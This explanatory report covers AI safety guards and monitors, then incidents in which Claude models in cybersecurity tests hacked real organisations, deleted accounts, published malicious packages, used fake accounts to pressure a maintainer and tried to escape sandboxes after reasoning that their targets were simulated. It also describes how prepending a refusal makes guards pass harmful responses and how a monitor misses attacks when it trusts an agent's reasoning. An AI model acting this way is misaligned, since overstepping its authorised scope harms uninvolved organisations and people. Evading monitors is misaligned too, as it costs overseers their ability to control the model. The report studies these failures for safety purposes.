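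The main measure is the share of all harmful responses that the guard flagged at first but passed after at least one of the three sentences was inserted. The table shows the results for sentences inserted at the start of the 282 harmful responses in one test set, WildGuardTest.

| Guard | Training data | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
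| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | Not disclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Not disclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Not disclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Not disclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

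WildGuard-7B had originally flagged 67% of the harmful responses, so the refusals made it miss more than half of those it had caught. The irrelevant control sentences made it miss about two. The refusals flipped the two Nemotron guards in about 5% of cases, but the control sentences flipped them nearly as often, so these guards show little sign of the shortcut.

The Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2, a data set with 5,200 added safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the harm or offering a different kind of help. A guard trained on such data can't recognise harmless responses by refusals alone. The comparison suggests that the training data caused the shortcut but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods.

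Smaller guards were generally more susceptible. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller version flipped 6 to 7.5 percentage points more often on average. A larger model may be better at using the rest of the response, though the study doesn't establish why size helps.

The wording of the inserted sentence also mattered. The words "I cannot" flipped WildGuard-7B's verdict on 4.6% of the harmful responses and the complete refusal flipped 21.4%, while "fulfill your request" alone flipped none. So the guard was responding to the meaning of a refusal, not to any single word. A surface pattern doesn't have to be a matter of spelling or format. A guard can correctly recognize a refusal and still be wrong to treat it as evidence that the rest of the response is safe.

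Mistaking the altered response for a refusal does not fully explain the guards' errors. Five of the guards label refusal separately from harm. When an inserted refusal flipped WildGuard-7B's verdict on harm, its refusal label also changed in 62% of cases, compared with 19% for Qwen3Guard-8B. In most of its errors, Qwen3Guard-8B therefore labeled the response harmless while still labeling it as complying with the harmful request, or had already mislabeled it on refusal before the insertion.

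### Removing the shortcut

Feng and colleagues also found a way to weaken the shortcut without retraining the guards. They attached an on/off switch to each attention head and neuron, the units that do a language model's computation. They then searched for a small set of units that reproduced the mistake but weren't needed for the guard's usual correct verdicts. For most guards, the search used 300 examples of the mistake and 150 ordinary ones. Finally, they switched off the units in the set permanently.

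The set contained between 0.7% and 8.6% of a guard's units. Across the seven treated guards, the average flip rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard-7B's fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The guards classified unaltered responses and recognised real refusals about as well as before. The search had used only refusals at the start of a response, but the repair also worked on refusals in the middle and at the end, and on a held-out data set. It worked least well on GuardReasoner-1B, whose flip rate was still 11.70%.

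A low flip rate can be misleading by itself, because a guard that flags very little has few correct verdicts left to flip. In one variant, the researchers switched off only neurons in WildGuard-7B, and the flip rate fell to zero, but the guard detected just 30% of harmful responses, down from 67%. The repair also needs examples of the mistake, so it can't remove a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

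Changing what a guard has to predict is a more general approach. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, argue that guards learn shortcuts because training asks them for a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", and any feature that separates the two labels will do. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, instead hides parts of the text and estimates how well it could fill them in under each label. Its score is

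log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe),

and a positive score means "unsafe". Every word in the text now counts towards the score, so a single alarming phrase should have less influence.

LLaDA-Guard was right on 88% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito, compared with 77% for WildGuard. Its verdict on a response also depended less on the accompanying prompt, changing in 6% of cases compared with about 30% for WildGuard. But the two scored almost the same (84.9 and 84.8 out of 100) on a standard measure that combines misses and false alarms. Llama Guard 3, which predicts a single verdict in the usual way, was right on 95% of the harmless prompts but did worse on the combined measure. The new objective seems to reduce some shortcuts without making the guard much better overall.

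### Probes that fail on unfamiliar data

A shortcut can also be hard to spot in a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's hidden states. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that the model computes to represent text as it processes a prompt. Probes are attractive as safety monitors because they need little compute, and because hidden states might represent harmfulness itself and not just the wording.

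In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the hidden states of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models at the last word of each prompt. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. On held-out prompts from the same two sets, accuracy was above 98%.

The researchers then tried harmful prompts from two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes flagged at most 43% of them, and one probe with 99.4% accuracy on its own data flagged none of the HarmBench prompts. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts. Their errors on unfamiliar prompts were therefore usually to classify harmful ones as safe, which is the more dangerous mistake for a monitor.

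Three further experiments looked for what the probes had learned.

- A simple word-counting classifier did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so a high score there required no grasp of harm.
- The researchers made harmful prompts harmless but kept their grammar, for instance by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still called 63% to 92% of these prompts malicious. When the researchers reworded the same harmless prompts in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.
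- On harmless questions with violent vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

The probes had mostly learned how the prompts in one collection were phrased, plus some trigger words. Using hidden states from other layers or other kinds of small classifier didn't help. The language models themselves were right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether the prompts were harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding.

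They also conclude that the problem is inherent to probing, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. Every probe was trained on one narrow pair of collections in which style and harmfulness went together, so by the loss argument we would expect almost any classifier to learn a shortcut from them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites other work in which probes reliably detected high-stakes conversations, often earlier and with less computation than text classifiers. More varied training data might have improved the result here too.

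### Test sets that contain the same cues

A shortcut is easiest to miss when the test set contains the cue too, as with the brightened dogs. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found such cues in AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used collections of harmful requests. Both overuse phrases that signal bad intentions, such as "without getting caught". The paper argues that real attackers rarely write like this because they have good reason to hide what they want.

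The requests are also repetitive. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to another one. At a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% are unique, compared with almost 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench is less repetitive, but 16% of its requests are duplicates at that looser standard, compared with 3.5% of a mathematics sample of the same size. For their own experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept 207 of the AdvBench requests. A model that refuses all 520 has therefore been tested on far fewer distinct requests.

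When the researchers reworded the requests to remove the telltale phrases but keep the intent, models that had refused nearly all of the originals answered most of the reworded versions. The original scores had measured the models' response to openly criminal language more than to criminal intent.

This also weakens one of the findings about probes. The language models identified harmful prompts almost perfectly, but those prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench. Some of that accuracy may come from detecting the trigger phrases rather than the harm itself.

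### Tests that change only the permission

A paired test prevents a guard from scoring well by using a shortcut. It presents the same action twice and changes only the fact that determines whether the action is acceptable. A guard that looks only at the action must give the same verdict both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right and scores 50%, however well it would do on ordinary data. The harmless twins that Wu and colleagues used for coding agents work on the same principle.

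*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind called AuthorizationPairs, with 50 scenarios about work such as payments, patient records and software releases. Each scenario fixes a request and a policy, then presents four sets of evidence, two that make the request lawful and two that make it forbidden. For example, an assistant is allowed to issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager has revoked it, even though the amount, the recipient and everything else about the refund are the same.

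Three security experts labelled the 200 cases independently. They all agreed on 186 and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers then tested eight guard set-ups on 160 of the cases, half lawful and half forbidden. If the guard's answer was unreadable, the system blocked the request.

| Guard set-up | Lawful requests allowed (of 80) | Forbidden requests allowed (of 80) | Unreadable verdicts (of 160) |
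|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65 | 6 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 72 | 14 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 69 | 17 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 46 | 47 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 76 | 58 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 72 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard allowed every lawful request and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. It checks text for a fixed list of harmful content, such as violence, and a refund request contains none. Jing and colleagues included it as a control because it was never meant to check permissions, so the result is not a fair measure of its quality. But it does show that checking for harmful content can be a very poor way to check permission.

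Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard got all 160 cases right. Because the lawful and forbidden versions of a request were identical, they had to use the evidence about who had authorised what. A guard can therefore avoid relying on the surface pattern, at least when it receives the policy and the relevant facts and has been built to apply them. However, Qwen3.5-27B generated about 1,350 tokens (word fragments) per decision, while the less accurate Qwen3.5-9B generated eight.

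The lawful cases are as important as the forbidden ones. When asked for a more detailed, structured review, Qwen3.5-9B let through none of the 80 forbidden requests, but it also allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. Most of its answers were unreadable, which is why 58 of the forbidden requests were stopped. When software forced the answers into the right format, the same model allowed 71 lawful requests and still no forbidden ones.

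Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard made no mistakes on the 160 cases in the benchmark's first part, but both made mistakes on the second. The second part uses public examples from OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that decide access by formal rules, and takes the correct answers from those systems. On 1,215 of these requests, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, with one wrong approval and ten wrong denials. GPT-OSS Safeguard was right only 84.2% of the time, mainly because it denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests.

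Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one request. It let a user named Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it, but under the policy, owning the document gave him no right to see the folder.

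## What happens when an AI agent misjudges its own situation as safe?

Unlike a guard model, which judges someone else's actions, an AI agent also has to judge its own situation, including what environment it is in and which systems it may access. Often nobody checks that judgement before the agent acts on it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models misjudged their situation during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of real organisations.

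Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's products because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. In fact, the machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

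### The four incidents

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session attacking its intended target, a fictional company, without success. It then found a real company with nearly the same name, noted that the website was real, and attacked it anyway. It downloaded user records, deleted an account, and stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the test.

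Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry to get the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it instead. One belonged to a security firm, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to enter the firm's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be "NOT okay", but it then decided the registry was simulated.

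An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model discovered that it could reach the internet and ran experiments to check whether it was the real internet. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica, assumed the neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets, and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

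The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to end the session, but the command didn't work, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. It also entered a third party's system, which it mistook for part of the exercise, and read one person's personal information.

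### Two explanations

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as intended. The models' prompts contained a false statement and an instruction to attack. Tests of this kind often contain realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that anything was wrong. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised its target was real.

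A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still partly blamed the test set-up, but also named two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to keep a convenient belief. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reached the same conclusion in September after a longer investigation. The company also withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them on the models' written reasoning.

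The explanations lead to different predictions. If the false prompt was the whole problem, evidence of the real internet should have weakened the models' belief in it, and a model with doubts should have held back. Anthropic tested this by replaying the transcripts from chosen points, sometimes after editing what the model had seen.

### How Mythos 5 treated the evidence

Researchers first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident by itself, such as a server's reply to a command, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. It described the output as simulated after 72% of its actions and did not address whether it was real after the other 27%.

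This comparison overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had not read the prompt's assurance that there was no internet. A model that trusted the assurance had good reason to discount the first signs that the internet was real. Suppose it started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would bring the odds to about even, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The odds should still have shifted towards the real internet if the signs were not independent, but more slowly, since a simulation good enough to fake one sign might fake the others.

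Mythos 5's answers changed in the opposite direction. When Anthropic paused the transcript shortly after the model committed to its plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged the possibility up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13%).

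In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researcher asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. Across all the exchanges where the model admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% it responded that everything was certainly simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or scaled back its actions. Even a 5% chance should have stopped it, because going ahead at those odds makes sense only if harming a real target would be less than 19 times as bad as solving the exercise would be good.

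The strongest evidence against the July explanation comes from replays in which the researchers made the signs of reality more obvious. Just before committing to publishing the package, the model noted that the target might be real in about 88% of replays with these edits, compared with 11% without them. It acted against targets outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the edits. But the edits may have changed what the model mentioned more than what it believed. When the researchers asked afterward about real-world impact, it acknowledged the possibility 17% of the time with the edits and 10% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

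When a line in the output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model seems to have assumed the target was simulated until it had proof otherwise. It should have confirmed this before attacking.

Momentum may be part of the explanation. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder of which systems were in scope, but in 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the decision. Anthropic found the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model.

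Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 did not express, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The tool produced some version of "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated. But such tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### How the other models went wrong

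Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real. But it assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network. In replays, the question of permission came up in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

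The edited replays support the same conclusion. Opus 4.7 accessed or attacked the real site in about 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. This is close to pure pattern-matching, with the model treating a familiar name and an open connection as a sign of permission, much as auto mode's classifier accepted evidence that merely looked like approval. The model was still reckless to attack a system it knew was real without checking.

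The early Opus 4.6 model resembles Opus 4.7. Its reasoning never described the environment as simulated, but it called its targets part of the exercise 87% of the time and considered that they might be unrelated third parties only 1% of the time. Its judgement shows less sign of being biased towards completing the task, since it repeatedly tried to give up. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth than the others.

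The research model is harder to classify because it tested its surroundings, as a careful agent should, but misread the results. During that period it interpreted 31% of the evidence as real, while a fresh copy interpreted 66% of the same evidence that way. When the researchers replayed the period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the error was not a fluke.

The model's decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, but it was a single observation and probably a lucky one. In replays of up to ten actions, starting from the moment it recognised the real company, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop.

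Whether the research model attacked depended on its circumstances. When the researchers gave it a working way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. This suggests that the impossible task did much to distort its judgement.

Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a model's judgement being skewed towards completing its task, but its excuse may have begun as a pattern learned in training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or application was fake. It was right that they were fake in those episodes, but it used the same reasoning in the incident, when it was wrong.

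Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state limits in prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a model has been told there is no internet and then finds a connection, it has a reason to think the connection is fake. An instruction to stay off the internet applies whether the connection is real or simulated.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

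Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in July 2026 during tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). This time the internet connection was intentional, because AISI chooses to test models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope across 122 runs of seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

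In the worst case, Mythos 5 unsuccessfully attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and using fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The model kept going after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and stopped only when it ran out of tokens.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

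The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes one experiment in which researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. The model's mistakes also all went in one direction, since it never gave a faulty argument that its targets were real. Honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction too.

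This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped the upload. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just received, while AISI put the information in a summary of past events, where it may have had less influence. The two experiments also used different scenarios, and neither was designed to test whether placement matters.

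### Whether newer models do better

For its September analysis, Anthropic built simulated tests that resemble the incidents. In the first, the model can complete a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic measured the share of 150 runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. The second test uses ordinary programming and data tasks that the model can't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to work in.

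| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking test | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on the hacking test. But they did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. The improvement over older models is clearer in the sandbox test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of its hacking runs, so its good sandbox result would have been a poor guide to its behavior in the hacking test.

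Anthropic warns against taking the rates at face value, since an automated auditor actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raises them. A more serious problem is that every model that did something severely harmful had first stated that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake, and in these tests that was true. A model that attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation might be harmless in real use, but the claim can't excuse the behaviour because Mythos 5 had also made it on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

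The same uncertainty affects good results. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

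Some evidence suggests that training plays a role. Anthropic left certain exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, including ones that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8.

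A later test gave lower rates for the newest models. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic gave six models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful resources outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, because this test measures a different and often milder kind of overstepping.

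### When a narrow task crowds out the danger

An assigned task can also affect what a model reports. In the radiology study that Shin published in June 2026, models asked about a lung nodule often left out a life-threatening second finding. For each scenario, let *R*(open) be 1 if the model reports the urgent finding when asked for everything significant, and 0 if it doesn't. *R*(task) is the same for the narrow request. The "inattentional gap" is

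*R*(open) − *R*(task),

averaged only over scenarios where *R*(open) is 1. This restriction excludes findings that the model could not have reported anyway, so the average is the share of reportable findings that the narrow task suppressed.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, reported the urgent finding in fewer than a tenth of the 64 nodule work-ups, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported it in about half. In 69% to 75% of scenarios, the OpenAI models completed the requested work-up but omitted the urgent finding. When told to report only the nodule, all four models omitted the urgent finding every time.

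Shin also gave the models chest images with a star or a faint disc pasted over a lung. When asked to count pairs of ribs, the OpenAI models never mentioned the star, and the Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models reported the star in 79% to 96% of images. The experiment copies a study in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla added to it.

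Answer length seems to matter. In a smaller set of 24 scenarios, asking a single question about the nodule cut reporting of the urgent finding from 100% to nearly zero, and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. With two more questions, the answers grew longer and Haiku mentioned the finding in 88% of scenarios, but the OpenAI models still never did.

The objection that the models were only following instructions is fair when the prompt asked them to report nothing but the nodule. It is weaker for the detailed work-up, which did not forbid anything, and a doctor who noticed a collapsed lung would be expected to mention it. Shin replies that people who miss the gorilla are following instructions too. The omission also isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.8 reported the urgent finding in 96% of scenarios even when the prompt forbade it to mention anything else. GPT-5 never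 reported it in any usable answer to a narrow request.

Shin's study shows that a model's ability to recognise a danger when asked about it is poor evidence that the model will raise it during another task. It does not show the biased reasoning found in Mythos 5, because Shin's models did not decide that the patient was safe. Other language models judged the answers, with only spot-checks by a human, and the scenarios were artificial. A second model that reread each case with an open-ended request recovered every omitted finding in 24 scenarios, but raised false alerts in 3 of 24 cases that had no urgent second finding.

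### The search for further cases

The organisations that Anthropic reached after the first three incidents had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found them when OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident prompted it to search its old test records. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The review began on July 23, and Anthropic had found the three incidents by the next day.

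This search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set from runs that also had internet access. That set included the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents. Its November report on Anthropic is about the pace of the company's AI research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the incident investigation.

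Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

A reviewer of this kind can make the same mistake as the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it concluded from the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated. When it could not read that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The wider search did catch the Mythos 5 incident, but finding all four incidents again is only modest evidence that it would catch others, because a search that detects 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic already knew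 what these four looked like.

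## What can a test with no failures rule out?

A test with no failures shows that a system's failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of trials, but it does not show that the system never fails.

Suppose a guard has an unknown chance *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p* and through *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean test would take a lot of luck. By convention, testers rule out any *p* that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest rate that remains is the solution of

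(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero failures in *n* trials bounds the failure rate at about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
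| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 3 |

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, which could be far lower. With no failures in *n* cases, the limit is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence and 4.6/*n* at 99%. If the test produces one failure, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

When testers bound a guard's miss rate, *n* must count only the dangerous cases tested. If 0.1% of everyday commands are dangerous, a sample of 3,000 includes about three dangerous ones on average, and 5% of such samples include none. A guard that approved everything would therefore have a 5% chance of a perfect result. To bound the miss rate at 3%, a tester needs 100 dangerous commands, and must either search about 100,000 everyday commands to find them or write them for the test.

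### 720 attempts, 72 attacks

In 2026, Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code's auto mode against prompt injection. An attack counted as successful if it would have led the agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or helping with fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 attack scenarios ten times, for a total of 720 attempts against a model. If all the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of such attacks below about 0.4%. But if an agent always responded to a scenario in the same way, the nine repeats would add no information, and the limit would be 3/72, or about 4%.

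The right figure lies between the two because repeats add some information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and work the next time. An attack that works one time in ten has a 90% chance of failing on a single attempt, but a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 safety prompts many times each. Models that looked alike after a few samples per prompt sometimes had substantially different failure rates when sampled more.

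However, repeats can't reveal anything about attacks outside the 72. If 4% of all such attacks always worked and the rest never did, a random set of 72 would contain none of the working ones about 5% of the time, and running each attack a thousand times would not lower that chance.

A standard formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario, 720 attempts are worth roughly

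720 / (1 + 9*ρ)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5 that is 131 attempts, and the limit is about 2.3%. Unfortunately, a test with no failures gives no way to estimate *ρ*, because every result is the same. Broadwater, who treats repeats as independent for convenience, warns that correlation would make the resulting estimates too optimistic.

Even 4% may be too low, because it was calculated as if the 72 scenarios were independent. If several use the same trick, there are effectively fewer than 72 tests. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could tailor them to the model in use.

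The attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of its coding agent, Codex. But they rarely worked on the newest Claude models even without auto mode. The average success rate there was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to stop, so the clean result is stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode.

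### What the limit takes for granted

The rule of three requires test cases that are independent and representative of actual use, and a reliable way to recognise failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Assuming the two rates are the same can lead to a large error. Suppose a guard passes a million trials, but one real case in a thousand is of a kind the test left out, and the guard fails on all of them. Its true failure rate is at least 0.1%, more than 300 times the limit in the table.

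If the tester recognises only a share *d* of the failures, the limit becomes 3/(*dn*). It doubles if half the failures go unnoticed, and there is no limit if all of them do. Checking can also be the slowest part of a test. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt may then be whether the "test oracle", which decides if each result is correct, can be trusted.

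A test with no failures can't rule out a kind of failure that nobody has foreseen. Testers can't write cases they haven't thought of. Sampling from real use is better because it can include kinds of case that nobody listed, but not kinds that have yet to occur. Even when a case does trigger a new kind of failure, the oracle, which is the check that decides whether a result is a failure, may pass it if it was built to look for known ones. In January 2026, a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, but Anthropic knew of no such case until July.

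### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Software engineers had this argument decades ago, over aircraft. Aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, since it allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. (The rule excluded software faults, an exemption they question.)

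By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combines what an observer believed before the test with what the test showed. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours is

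*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justifies even odds that the system will run another thousand without failure. Justifying even odds for a billion hours requires a billion hours of operation without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Testing many units at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but the wait can still be too long to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, its first failure would take about 1.1 million years to appear on one unit and 114 years on 10,000 units. They allow an exception for systems that make few decisions. If a system makes only one decision a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second,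 the wait on one unit falls to about 1.3 years.

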